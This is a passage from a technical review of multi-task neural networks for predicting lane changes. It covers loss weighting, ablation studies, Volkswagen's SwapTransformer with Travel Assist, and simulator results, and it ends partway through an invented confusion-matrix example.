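Without the two logarithms, the program could make the total tiny by raising both spreads, and so ignore the data. The logarithms give each spread a definite best value. For a speed loss of 9, the best σ₁ is 3, so the weight is 1/18 and the weighted loss is 0.5. For a class loss of 0.36, the best weight is about 1.4, and the weighted loss is again 0.5. If speed were measured in kilometres per hour, its weight would shrink to 1/233 and its weighted loss would still be 0.5, so the choice of unit no longer matters.

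This calculation also shows that the method ends up weighting each task by the inverse of its loss, much like the rule in *D2ML*. It can therefore go wrong in the same way when the size of a task's loss doesn't match the size of its gradient. The formula for the classification task is an approximation that is exact only when σ₂ equals 1.

Learning the loss weights worked well in the original experiment, which used street images. A network trained only to estimate depth had an error of 0.640 pixels. Training on both depth and object classes lowered the depth error to 0.573 with the best fixed weights and to 0.533 with learned weights.

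Other methods use the gradients. GradNorm adjusts the loss weights during training so that no task's gradient overwhelms the others, and *Towards Compact Autonomous Driving Perception with Balanced Learning and Multi-sensor Fusion* (2026) uses a modified version for a network with many driving-perception tasks. With only two tasks, such methods may help little once the losses are scaled sensibly. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) proves that if the two gradients on the shared layers are equally large, four specialised methods all give the tasks equal weights. Real gradients are never exactly equal in size, but the proof suggests starting with sensible scales and trying a specialised method only if one task still performs poorly.

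### One predicted speed for two possible futures

The mean squared error has another weakness, which no loss weight can fix. Suppose a car is closing in on a slower vehicle, and its driver is equally likely to brake to 20 m/s and stay behind or to move left and continue at 30 m/s. A prediction of 20 m/s is exactly right half of the time and wrong by 10 m/s the other half, so its average squared error is 50. A prediction of 30 m/s has the same average squared error. A prediction of 25 m/s is always wrong by 5 m/s, so its average squared error is only 25. Training therefore steers the network towards 25 m/s, a speed at which the car will not drive in either case.

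The class head doesn't have this problem, since it can report 50% for keeping the lane and 50% for changing left. But the total loss adds the two task losses as if class and speed were independent given the features, so the outputs can't show that 30 m/s goes with the lane change and 20 m/s with staying, even though the two heads share layers.

For crossings more than 3.2 seconds away, the network of Mozaffari and colleagues also typically predicted too short a time to lane change, with a median error above half a second. The team attributes this to the input, which contains little information about timing before the vehicle begins to drift. That fits the averaging problem, because a network that can't tell 3 seconds from 5 does best by predicting a time in between.

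Replacing the squared error with the absolute error helps only partly. If the speed has an 80% chance of being 30 m/s and a 20% chance of being 20 m/s, the expected squared error is lowest for a prediction of 28 m/s. The expected absolute error is lowest for 30 m/s, which is a speed that can occur, but the prediction still leaves out the 20 m/s outcome.

Several kinds of output can preserve it:

- **A spread.** The network predicts a mean and a σ for each situation. In the example it would report 25 m/s with a spread of 5. This still puts the most probability on a speed that won't occur, but it warns the controller that the number is unreliable.
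- **A speed for each class.** The network predicts one speed for keeping the lane and another for changing left. Schreier and colleagues did something similar in 2016, according to the literature review in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*. They estimated the probability of each manoeuvre and then ran a separate motion model for each. The method fails when the fork lies within one class, for example when a driver who stays in the lane may or may not have to brake.
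- **Several candidate futures.** The network outputs a fixed number of candidates with a probability for each. *ILNet* (2025), a model that predicts vehicles' paths, trains them by a rule called winner-takes-all.

Winner-takes-all training corrects only the candidate closest to what really happened. If two candidates start at 24 and 27 m/s and the car ends up at 20, only the first moves, towards 20. If another car ends up at 30, only the second moves, towards 30. Over many samples they settle near 20 and 30, and a cross-entropy loss trains the network to estimate how probable each one is. A candidate that is never the closest is never updated, so some candidates can end up useless.

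Averaging should be less of a problem for SwapTransformer because its labels come from a consistent program, but the planned switch to labels from human drivers would bring the problem back.

### What sharing did in one controlled test

Mozaffari and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to test what each contributes, so their paper is the clearest evidence on joint training for lane changes. They expected the time head, which has the harder task, to benefit from features the class head had learned.

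The network also trained in stages, from easy to hard. In the first pass through the data, it trained only on lane changes within 0.2 seconds of the crossing, and γ was 0, so only the classification loss counted. Each pass then added one second to the range and 0.2 to γ until the sixth, when the range reached 5.2 seconds before the crossing and γ reached 1. Both stayed there for the remaining passes. Training lasted at most 20 passes and ended early if the validation loss stopped improving.

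The table gives the results on the validation data. The AUC measures how well the probabilities separate lane changes from lane keeping, with 100 as the best score. The timing error is the root mean squared error in seconds.

| Network | AUC of the class | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Class only | 88.4 | – |
| Time only | – | 0.804 s |
| Both, sharing filters | 83.1 | 0.805 s |
| Both, with attention | 86.9 | 0.796 s |
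| Both, with attention and near crossings first | 87.8 | 0.809 s |
| Both, with attention and rising γ | 88.0 | 0.774 s |
| Both, with attention and both kinds of staging | 89.4 | 0.774 s |

Sharing alone lowered the classifier's AUC by more than five points and did not improve the timing. Attention recovered most of that drop, and staged training brought the shared network's AUC one point above the class-only network's. The timing improved by 0.03 seconds, or about 4%, and nearly all of that gain came with the rising γ. The final γ of 1 also fits the probability interpretation, since it implies a spread of 0.71 seconds, close to the network's actual error.

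The table doesn't show that joint training beat separate training, because the class-only and time-only networks had neither attention nor staging. Attention added almost four points to the shared network. If it added even two to the class-only network, that network would have scored higher than the shared one. Attention and staging may have offset a loss in performance that sharing caused.

The differences are also small compared with the variation between recordings. The full network's timing error was 0.63 seconds on the five test recordings and 0.77 seconds on the five validation recordings. That gap of about 0.15 seconds is five times the gain from joint training. Training each version several times from different random starting weights would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

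The network classified 83% of the test samples correctly, with the three classes about equally common. It caught 85% of the lane-change samples, and 85% of its lane-change predictions were right. On average, it settled on the correct class 3.96 seconds before the crossing. It caught nearly all lane changes less than 1.5 seconds away and 60% of those 5.2 seconds away, about one and a half times the rate of the earlier methods that the team retrained on the same data.

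The best of those was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It was right in 79% of cases. It detected more of the lane-change samples (90%), but only 75% of its lane-change predictions were right. A separate LSTM predicted the time with an error of 0.84 seconds. All these rival models used different layers and mostly different inputs, so the comparison supports the design as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

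The attention weights suggest what the network used. As the truck in the earlier example got closer to crossing back into the right-hand lane, the weight on the area behind it to the right, where the slower truck was, rose from 34% to 88%. For the car that moved left, most of the weight was on the front left. Both areas are plausibly relevant, but a weight on an area doesn't prove that the prediction depended on the vehicle in it.

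### How later models share their layers

*Lane Change Intention Recognition and Vehicle Status Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yuan, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2023) keeps the lane-change classifier separate and feeds its output into a second network, which predicts the vehicle's motion over the next two seconds. The team shared layers only among quantities that were correlated in the data, such as speed, heading and rate of turning, and left out forward acceleration because it was not. They rescaled all values and weighted the losses equally.

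The second network has three versions: an LSTM, a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis, and a TCN with attention. The table gives the average absolute errors on data from drone footage of an Asian motorway.

| Network | Speed error, separate | Speed error, shared | Turning-rate error, separate | Turning-rate error, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.86 m/s | 0.39 m/s | 2.4°/s | 2.0°/s |
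| TCN | 0.91 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 8.2°/s | 2.9°/s |
| TCN with attention | 0.53 m/s | 5.24 m/s | 0.56°/s | 0.60°/s |

Sharing improved every prediction made by the two plain networks, but it increased the speed error of the network with attention tenfold. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the tasks needed attention to different parts of the history, which a single mechanism could not fully provide. So large an increase could also mean that this version failed to train properly. Either way, attention does not reliably make up for accuracy lost through sharing, although it helped Mozaffari and colleagues. The shared LSTM predicted speed best, and the separate attention network predicted the turning rate best.

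Their separate classifier reached 98.2% accuracy, but data leakage probably inflated this figure, because the team extracted about 37,600 lane-change sequences from only 545 vehicles and split the data at random.

**Sharing through gates.** *A Novel Temporal Multi-Gate Mixture-of-Experts Approach*, a second paper by Yuan, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023), returns class prediction to the shared network. A shared TCN feeds twelve small LSTMs, called experts. Each task has its own gate, which gives the experts weights that add up to one, so class prediction can rely on some experts and position prediction on others. This reduces the conflict between tasks while keeping some sharing. The task weights in the loss are learned with the method of Kendall and colleagues.

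With six seconds of history, the network classified 95.4% of the samples correctly, and its typical error in lateral position was 0.30 metres. A plain LSTM classified 88.0% correctly, with a typical error of 0.63 metres. Because the team compared the network only with that LSTM, we can't tell how much the experts, the gates and the learned weights each contributed to the improvement. Removing either the warning of possible collisions or the measure of how much the vehicles' speeds differ from the inputs lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points.

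The high accuracy did not carry over to a later test by another team. Lu, Xu and colleagues ran the mixture-of-experts network on NGSIM and highD in *KnowLCP*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Only 70% to 75% of its lane-change predictions were right, and it caught a similar share of the lane changes. Precision on lane changes is a different measure from overall accuracy, and the data and labelling rules also differ, but the drop is a strong reason not to compare headline figures between papers.

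KnowLCP uses one transformer to predict the lane-change class and another to predict the path. Features from the first feed into the attention layers of the second, so the path prediction can account for a growing tendency to change lanes. The class prediction also uses the time to collision with nearby vehicles, and the path prediction uses a physical model of how a car can move.

Lu and colleagues add the two losses without weighting them, because they consider the tasks equally important. Their path loss is the root mean squared error, which is about 1 metre on highD, while the class loss is only 0.05 when the network gives the true class a 95% probability. This imbalance could be serious in a network with fully shared layers. It probably matters much less here, because each transformer learns mainly from its own loss and their optimizer, Adam, adjusts its steps for the usual size of the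 gradients.

On both datasets, 97% to 98% of KnowLCP's lane-change predictions were right, and it detected a similar share of the actual lane changes. The next best method reached 88% to 91%. But the task was easier than forecasting a lane change several seconds ahead. The samples run from 2 seconds before the start of a lane change to 4 seconds after it, and the network takes 3 seconds of history as input. If that history is the first half of the sample, the input includes the first second of the manoeuvre.

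Removing the link from the class to the path increased the path error in lane changes from 1.02 to 1.09 metres on highD and from 3.87 to 4.13 metres on NGSIM. It also lowered the share of correct lane-change predictions by one to two points. Removing the collision times lowered the classifier's accuracy by about five points. In lane keeping, the best path-only model was slightly more accurate than KnowLCP (an error of 0.96 against 0.98 metres on highD), so the class seems to improve the predicted path only when there is a manoeuvre. Lu and colleagues also warn that, with the link, a wrong class may spoil the predicted path.

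*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* links the tasks in a similar way but covers every vehicle in the scene, and adds a loss that penalises paths that can't all happen together. It reached about 90% accuracy on NGSIM. *Trajectory and Velocity Prediction of Cut-In Vehicles With Deep Learning Method* (2024), by Wang, Lu and colleagues, treats cut-ins as different enough from other lane changes to need their own model. The model uses a transformer to take in the traffic and an LSTM to predict both path and speed, and it outperformed three other networks on cut-ins from NGSIM.

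### Does the type of network matter?

De Cristofaro and colleagues compared an LSTM, a CNN and a transformer on the class alone, with no second loss. They tried three versions of each. With two seconds of history, the version of each type that they judged best had these accuracies on highD:

| Prediction horizon | LSTM | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 94.4% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| 4 s | 89.6% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
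| 5 s | 81.0% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| 6 s | 78.5% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The gap between the best and worst type is 3 to 7 points, much smaller than the effect of the horizon. A transformer with four layers did no better than one with a single layer. The team chose the best versions by their test scores, so all the figures are slightly too high. The comparison is weak evidence against LSTMs in general, because the LSTM layers had only one or two units each, compared with 512 in the LSTMs that Mozaffari and colleagues tested.

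Nearly all the errors were confusions between changing lanes and staying. At the three-second horizon, the transformer missed 67 of 1,714 lane changes and never mistook left for right. The hard part of the classification task is predicting whether a vehicle will change lanes, so a second output helps only if it improves that prediction.

### When joint training helps and when it hurts

Joint training has helped most when the quantities describe the same movement. A vehicle's speed, heading and turning rate change together during a lane change, and sharing layers among them cut the average errors of two of Yuan and colleagues' three networks by about a quarter. The class and the timing of a lane change are less alike. The class depends on whether the driver has a reason and a gap to move, while the timing depends largely on how far the vehicle has drifted. When Mozaffari and colleagues made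 both tasks share the same few filters, AUC fell by five points. Gates or a link between two networks give each task more capacity for its own features. The results are encouraging, but they don't include a comparison with a fully separate version of the same design.

Linking the class prediction to a numeric one also brings small gains compared with other choices. In KnowLCP, the link added one or two points, while the collision times added about five. In De Cristofaro and colleagues' data, predicting one second further ahead lowered scores by 3 to 9 points. An engineer with limited time should settle the inputs, the labels and the scale of the losses before working on how the tasks share layers.

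A fair test trains the two single-task networks with the same layers, attention, training stages and data split as the joint network, and repeats each run from several random starts. If the joint network performs only as well as the single-task ones, it can still be the better choice for a car, because the shared layers run once instead of twice on a computer with limited capacity. If one task gets worse, it matters which one, because an extra half second of timing error five seconds before a lane crossing is easier to tolerate than a missed lane change one second before it.

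## From five predicted steps to one command

Volkswagen's SwapTransformer predicts a lane-change class and a speed for five time steps, 0.5 seconds apart. All five predictions are commands for the assisted car, but Travel Assist acts only on the first. Shamsoshoara and colleagues have trained a separate network to forecast what other vehicles will do, and they want to add its forecasts as an input later.

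### Inputs and swapped attention

SwapTransformer receives the last five seconds of driving in two forms. One is a series of small overhead images that show where the lanes run and how the road curves. Each image is 50 pixels wide and 100 long, and each pixel covers half a metre, so it shows an area of 25 by 50 metres, with 30 metres of road ahead of the assisted car and 20 behind. At 80 km/h, the top of the speed range in the data, the car covers those 30 metres in 1.35 seconds, but the network has to predict 2.5 seconds ahead. A standard image network, ResNet-18, turns the images into features. Larger image networks did about as well in tests but needed more computing.

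The other form is a list of numbers. For the assisted car, it contains the speed, the lane, the lane-change status, the speed limit and whether there is a lane to the left or right. For each of up to 20 surrounding vehicles, it contains the speed, the position relative to the assisted car, the lane and the length.

The "swap" in the name refers to how the network processes this list. Five seconds of it can be laid out as a table with a row for each moment and a column for each quantity, such as the speed of the vehicle in front. One block of attention layers compares the rows, which can reveal that the gap ahead has been shrinking for two seconds. The network then swaps the rows and columns so that the next block compares the quantities with each other, which can reveal that the vehicle in front is slower than the one in the left lane. The blocks alternate in this way to the end, whereas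 without the swap they would all compare along the same direction.

### Four losses with equal weight

One head uses the resulting features to give probabilities for OSHA's four lane-change classes, and another gives the speed, each for all five predicted steps. Training uses losses for class and speed, plus two for auxiliary tasks. The controller never uses the auxiliary predictions, which serve only to improve the shared features.

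One auxiliary task is to predict the assisted car's own path. The network outputs four control points, C₁ to C₄, that define a smooth curve called a Bézier curve:

B(t) = (1−t)⁴C₀ + 4(1−t)³t C₁ + 6(1−t)²t² C₂ + 4(1−t)t³ C₃ + t⁴C₄

Here t runs from 0 at the start of the curve to 1 at its end, and C₀ is the car's current position. The loss compares points on the curve with the recorded positions and gives point i the weight e^(1/(K−i)) − 1, where K is a constant that depends on the number of points. With five points numbered from 0 and K = 5, the weights are 0.22, 0.28, 0.40, 0.65 and 1.72, so the farthest point counts almost eight times as much as the nearest.

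The other auxiliary task is to reproduce the distance between every pair of vehicles. The 20 surrounding vehicles and the assisted car form 210 pairs, and the loss ignores any pair with a missing vehicle. The distances have no time index, so they seem to describe the vehicles' current rather than future positions.

The total loss is the unweighted sum of the four losses. If the distances are in metres and the speeds in metres per second, the sum is badly unbalanced. A network that guesses blindly among four classes has a class loss of 1.39. A speed error of 2 m/s adds 4, a path error of 2 metres at every point adds about 2.6, and a distance error of 5 metres adds 25. The lane-change decision, which matters most on the road, would then make up about 4% of the total. That share is only a rough guide to the decision's influence on training, but it is low enough to justify rescaling the distances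 or trying other weights.

### One step used, then a new prediction

Travel Assist uses only the first predicted step, an example of receding-horizon control. The system plans several steps ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, observes the situation again and replans. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and vehicles, defines this method as executing K of H predicted actions before replanning. For SwapTransformer, H is 5 and K is 1.

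In practice the car uses even less than one full step. The simulator exchanges data with the network 50 times a second. If the network makes a new prediction each time, it makes 25 more in the half second that the first step covers. At 80 km/h the car travels 44 centimetres between predictions, compared with 11 metres if it completed each first step before using a new prediction.

The system replans because the later steps are predicted from old information. Suppose the assisted car is closing in on a slow vehicle, and the network predicts "keep lane" for the first two steps and "change left" for the third, 1.5 seconds away. After 0.3 seconds, a car in the left lane speeds up. A controller that followed the whole plan would still command the lane change at 1.5 seconds. If the network makes a new prediction every 0.02 seconds, its input includes the faster car from 0.3 seconds on, and it can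 drop the lane change. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026), a paper on robot control, measures how reactive a system is by comparing each action the robot carries out with the one the same network would output from a new observation at that moment.

Frequent replanning takes more computing time, and each new prediction may be inconsistent with the one before. *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026) warns that asking a large network for a new plan at every control step delays a robot's response and makes its motors chatter. Volkswagen's network is small, so the delay matters less, but a speed command that jumps up and down 50 times a second would still be a problem unless Travel Assist smooths it. In *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026), a second network chooses how much of each plan the robot carries out, so that it follows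 longer stretches in stable phases and replans often when it has to react quickly. A car could similarly replan less on an empty motorway and more when a gap is closing.

The recorded labels also shift the timing slightly, because the label for the first step comes from 0.5 seconds ahead. The network therefore learns the command that the rule-based program would give half a second later. This works for speed, because a controller needs a target to adjust towards. But Travel Assist carries out a lane-change command at once, so the assisted car may begin its lane changes up to half a second earlier than it would under the rule-based program.

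### What the other four steps are for

Shamsoshoara and colleagues predict the later steps to help the network learn how the situation will develop. The idea is the same as with the auxiliary tasks. Two seconds before the program moves left, the label for the first step is still "keep lane", just as it would be on an empty road. The label for the fourth step is already "change left", so training pushes the shared layers to detect the slow vehicle ahead before the lane change is due.

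This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, because none of the five networks it compares predicts the first step alone. The later steps can also miss a lane-change command, because after processing a command lasts about 0.4 seconds in the labels, and the steps are 0.5 seconds apart. When a command falls between two steps, the labels jump from "keep lane" straight to "transition".

Joint prediction has another benefit in robotics that SwapTransformer mostly gives up. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) explains that predicting a sequence as a whole means the robot doesn't have to make each decision independently. The commands in two seconds of one plan at least fit together, but if a controller takes only the first step of every plan, nothing guarantees that one command fits the next.

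*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes this problem in a driving planner. When a system chooses afresh in every frame, it may switch between paths that are all acceptable but have different speeds. The remedy in that paper is a plan memory. The planner keeps the shape of the newly chosen path but changes its timing so that it continues the plan from half a second earlier. The acceleration moves smoothly from its present value a₀ towards a new value a∞:

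a(t) = a∞ + (a₀ − a∞) × e^(−t / 0.6 s)

If the car is moving at constant speed and the new plan is to accelerate at 1 m/s², the planned acceleration is 0.57 m/s² after half a second and 0.81 m/s² after one second. A small network then adjusts the timing further.

The discarded steps could also serve as a warning. The second step of a plan and the first step of a plan made 0.5 seconds later describe the same moment. If one is 22 m/s and the other 17 m/s, either the traffic has changed or the network is giving inconsistent predictions. *CodeWAM* (2026), a planner for self-driving cars, carries the previous plan forward and favors new plans that agree with it. In one sequence with a new plan every half second, its planned speeds stayed compatible through three updates, while those of two rival planners broke the consistency limit. This test measured agreement between plans, and no car drove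 them.

For lane changes, even a brief contradiction can have an effect, because Travel Assist leaves its waiting state when it receives a lane-change command. Suppose the network is right in 99.99% of frames and every error is a false lane-change command. At 50 frames a second, with errors spread at random, the car would get a false command every 200 seconds on average. Real errors come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate incidents, but the same per-frame accuracy can still mean several needless indicator signals an hour. An engineer could require the same command in, say, five frames in a row, which would delay a lane change by only a tenth of a second.

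### How an average can hide the error that matters

Researchers often report a single error averaged over all the predicted steps. The illustrations in *CodeWAM*, for instance, give the average of six position errors, measured every half second up to 3 seconds. A network with a lower average error can still be the worse choice for a controller that uses only the first step. The table gives invented speed errors, in metres per second, for two networks.

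| | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | Average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.70 |
| Network B | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.07 |

Network B has the better average and a much better mean squared error. In the car, though, its error would be 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h), compared with 0.2 m/s for network A.

The same arithmetic affects training. Speeds further ahead are usually harder to predict, so most errors follow the same pattern as network A's. The first step contributes only 0.5% of network A's squared error, so improving it would barely reduce the training loss. A larger weight on the first step would help, but SwapTransformer's path loss has its largest weight at the far end. The class output has the same problem, because a network that gets only the first of the five steps wrong is still 80% accurate.

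Results from a driving competition suggest that the early steps matter most when predictions control a car. *Predictive Driver Model*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, describes an entry in the nuPlan challenge, which scored planners both against recorded drives and in simulated driving. The team found that simulation scores depended strongly on the first two seconds of the planned path, while scores against recordings depended mostly on its endpoint. Rule-based planners did better in simulation and learned planners did better against recordings, so the team combined the two.

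### Why a forecast needs its later steps

If SwapTransformer's first predicted step were a forecast of a target vehicle, it would be almost useless. Suppose the assisted car is travelling at 30 m/s in the left lane, and a truck 30 metres ahead in the right lane is travelling at 22 m/s and will cut in in three seconds. The assisted car has to slow by 8 m/s to match the truck's speed. If it starts braking immediately at a gentle 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by 16 metres before the speeds match, leaving 14 metres.

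If the warning comes only 0.5 seconds before the crossing, the assisted car continues at 30 m/s for another 2.5 seconds and closes 20 metres of the gap to the truck. With 10 metres left, it has to brake at 3.2 m/s² just to avoid touching the truck, and much harder to keep a reasonable distance. A planner therefore needs the forecast for two, three or more seconds ahead, but Travel Assist discards that part when it uses the prediction as a command.

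Model predictive control, a common way to plan a car's movements, combines the two uses. The planner compares many possible series of commands for the assisted car over the next few seconds, using forecasts of the other vehicles for the whole period. It applies the beginning of the best series, discards the rest and starts again. The later steps of the forecasts still affect the first command, because they help determine which series is best. SwapTransformer does not make this comparison, so any foresight it has must come from its training. That is a good reason to add the forecasts as an input.

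The forecasts have to be steady as well as accurate. *Closing the Loop* (2025) combined several forecasting networks with several planners in simulation. When a forecast jumped between different behaviours from moment to moment, a planner based on model predictive control kept replanning, and the car drove jerkily. This happened most with two versions of a forecasting network called AutoBot, whose forecasts were by far the least consistent over time. A second planner of a similar type was less sensitive to the jumps. They may have occurred because two behaviours had nearly the same probability, so a tiny change in the input could swap their order.

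### From command to lane change

Once the network commands a lane change, Travel Assist takes over. Shamsoshoara and colleagues describe it as a controller with seven states:

1. **None.** The controller waits and accepts a lane-change command.
2. **Instantiated.** The car switches on its indicator for a set time.
3. **Ready to change.** The controller checks whether the move is safe.
4. **Start movement.** If it is, the car begins to move sideways.
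5. **Interrupted.** If it isn't, the controller stops the attempt, which counts as failed.
6. **Success** or **failed.** After a movement, the controller checks whether the car has actually changed lanes.

After a failed attempt the controller goes back to "None", and the network can ask again.

The controller takes lane-change commands only in the "None" state, so the network can keep revising the speed but can't easily cancel a lane change. Once the indicator is on, a newer prediction of "keep lane" seems to have no effect, and only the controller's own check can stop the manoeuvre. The sideways movement also appears to follow a fixed pattern in production cars. Mattas and colleagues found that each of the five systems they tested moved sideways in nearly the same way every time, whatever the car's forward speed, with the sideways speed rising and falling in a smooth wave. Human drivers'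 lane changes didn't have this regular shape.

SUMO, the traffic simulation program that moves the other vehicles, also checks whether the lane change is sensible. It may have blocked some of the network's bad commands before they had any consequences in the simulator. A real car would have only the check in the "ready to change" state.

How reliable that check is in production cars is a matter for measurement. Cellina, Kriston and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Proving Ground*, tested one on the A31 motorway in France in March 2026. They don't name the make. A second car approached from behind in the next lane at a chosen speed, and the driver of the test car asked for a lane change when the second car was 20 to 60 metres away. UN Regulation No 79, under which the car had its approval, sets the minimum distance to the approaching car at the moment the test car crosses the marking:

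distance = (v₂ − v₁) × 0.4 s + (v₂ − v₁)² / (2 × 3 m/s²) + v₁ × 1 s

Here v₁ is the speed of the car changing lanes and v₂ that of the approaching car. The formula gives the approaching driver 0.4 seconds to react, assumes they then brake at 3 m/s², and leaves a one-second gap between the cars after braking. If the car changing lanes is travelling at 110 km/h and the approaching car at 130 km/h, the distance is 38 metres. If both are travelling at 110 km/h, it is 31 metres.

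The car completed 18 of 27 lane changes and called off the other nine. In six of the 18, the approaching car was closer than the regulation allows, and in three of those the shortfall was clearly larger than the measurement error. All six happened at small speed differences, where the minimum distance is little more than the one-second gap, and none felt dangerous to the people in the cars. The approval test covers only one case in which the system must call off a lane change, on a test track at under 100 km/h. So the check works in most cases, but it may miss some network commands that break the rules.

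A driver's request and a network's command may also need different handling. Volkswagen's 2027 models for the United States change lanes only after the driver uses the turn signal, and they wait up to 12 seconds for traffic to clear, Carscoops reports. Waiting is sensible when a driver is watching and can cancel. If a network had given the command, the reason for overtaking might be gone long before the 12 seconds were up. The controller in the SwapTransformer study avoids this by ending the attempt when the check fails, after which the network can issue a new command.

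The speed ranges don't match either. According to Volkswagen, the version of Travel Assist that uses data from other cars in its fleet offers lane changes only above 90 km/h. OSHA's speed limits stop at 80 km/h, so the network learned to change lanes at speeds where that version would not. Later versions overlap with the data a little, with a threshold of about 68 km/h in Volkswagen's *The T-Roc automatically changes lanes on the motorway* and 45 mph (72 km/h) in the American models.

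### Results in the simulator

Shamsoshoara and colleagues compared five networks in the simulator. The simplest is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no attention layers. The others are a plain transformer, a transformer with the auxiliary tasks, a transformer with swapping, and SwapTransformer, which has both the auxiliary tasks and swapping. Each trained for 300 passes through the data, which took about two days on eight graphics processors.

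The training data come from a three-lane loop 3.2 kilometres long with no trucks, according to Volkswagen's *The OSHA dataset*. For the test, the team built a track with different curves and used traffic densities of 5, 15 and 25 vehicles per kilometre. Each network drove 50 episodes, apparently at each density, because every overtaking figure is a multiple of one fiftieth. It had up to 400 seconds per episode to finish one lap. The table gives the averages, with the spread where the study reports one. The speed difference is the gap between the car's speed and the limit.

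| Measure | Traffic | MLP | Plain transformer | With auxiliary tasks | With swapping | SwapTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time (s) | light | 181.2 ± 9.2 | 170.3 ± 4.2 | 171.8 ± 3.4 | 174.3 ± 5.8 | 168.7 ± 2.0 |
| | medium | 192.0 ± 7.8 | 174.1 ± 3.5 | 178.8 ± 8.1 | 182.3 ± 7.9 | 170.0 ± 2.5 |
| | dense | 193.6 ± 7.4 | 179.7 ± 7.2 | 193.1 ± 11.8 | 195.1 ± 12.3 | 176.9 ± 9.3 |
| Speed difference (m/s) | light | 3.19 ± 0.70 | 2.11 ± 0.46 | 2.25 ± 0.35 | 2.73 ± 0.99 | 2.09 ± 0.50 |
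| | medium | 4.16 ± 0.98 | 2.81 ± 1.28 | 2.90 ± 0.75 | 3.26 ± 0.94 | 2.45 ± 1.20 |
| | dense | 4.37 ± 0.77 | 3.45 ± 1.66 | 4.19 ± 1.44 | 4.20 ± 0.98 | 3.55 ± 1.97 |
| Overtakes per lap | light | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| | medium | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| | dense | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

SwapTransformer finished its laps fastest at all three traffic densities, but the plain transformer was close behind. SwapTransformer led by 1.6 seconds in light traffic, 4.1 in medium and 2.8 in dense, or between 1% and 2.4% of the lap time. If the spreads are standard deviations over 50 laps, the lead in medium traffic is about seven times its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary by chance. The lead is 2.4 times its standard error in light traffic and 1.7 times in dense traffic, so the lead in dense traffic could well be due to chance.

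The plain transformer kept 0.1 m/s closer to the speed limit than SwapTransformer in dense traffic, and SwapTransformer kept 0.02 m/s closer in light traffic. Both differences are far too small to mean anything given the spreads. SwapTransformer's clearest advantage in speed, 0.36 m/s in medium traffic, is about one and a half standard errors.

The overtaking figures are the least certain. SwapTransformer's best result, 0.38 per lap, is 19 overtakes in 50 laps, against 14 for the plain transformer, and a difference of five can easily arise by chance. In light traffic, the network with only the auxiliary tasks overtook most often, ten times to SwapTransformer's eight. These are small numbers for a system that Volkswagen designed to overtake. The table has no row for the rule-based program the system learned from, so it doesn't show how often that program would have overtaken in the same traffic.

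Swapping alone did worse than the plain transformer on all nine comparisons in the table, and the auxiliary tasks alone did worse on eight. Shamsoshoara and colleagues explain that these two networks had not finished learning after 300 passes. They expect both to overtake the plain transformer with longer training, but did not test this. They think the combination learns faster because each part helps the other. The unweighted sum of losses could also explain why the auxiliary tasks did harm on their own, though not why swapping did.

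All the networks started from the same random seed, so the spreads measure variation between laps, not between training runs. Retraining the plain transformer from another seed might change its lap time by as much as the roughly two seconds that separate it from SwapTransformer. However, the comparison favours the plain transformer in one way, because the team tuned the learning rate and other settings on that network and then used them for the rest.

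Shamsoshoara and colleagues noticed that the predicted path often bends towards the next lane just before the lane-change command, and they take this as proof that the auxiliary tasks improve the main ones. But both outputs use the same features and were trained on the same drives, so they would agree whether or not the auxiliary tasks helped.

The study's most serious omission is safety data. It gives no collision rate and doesn't report how often Travel Assist or SUMO refused a command. Its three measures all reward driving fast and overtaking, so a network that squeezed into short gaps could score better than a careful one. The missing figures would have been easy to collect, since Volkswagen's published data contain a column for the type of collision and another for the controller's state. Without them, the results show that the network can drive laps in simulated traffic, but not how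 safely it does so.

### Since 2024

In January 2024, the team put testing on real motorways first on its list of next steps. They already had recordings from cars with Travel Assist, and a fleet was ready to collect more. As of December 2026, there is no published road test of SwapTransformer and no known successor.

Volkswagen is testing a new version of Travel Assist on Tayron and ID.4 cars across Europe, according to Tessier (2026) in *Volkswagen Travel Assist 3.0 imite la conduite humaine*. It combines data from cameras, radar and the navigation system, and is meant to drive more smoothly and more like a human. The driver must keep both hands on the wheel and watch the road, even during assisted lane changes. There is no public evidence that this version uses SwapTransformer or anything derived from it.

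## Scoring the predictions

Volkswagen tested SwapTransformer by letting it drive in a simulator. Most researchers who forecast other vehicles' lane changes use an open-loop test instead, running the network on recorded traffic and comparing its predictions with what the vehicles did next. In such a test, the same network can score 94% or 15% on the same measure, depending on how common lane changes are in the test data.

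### Hits, misses and false alarms

A confusion matrix counts how often each true class met each predicted class. This invented one has 100 samples of each class.

| What the vehicle did | Predicted keep lane | Predicted left | Predicted right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its lane | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Changed left | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| Changed right | 13 | 3 | 84 |

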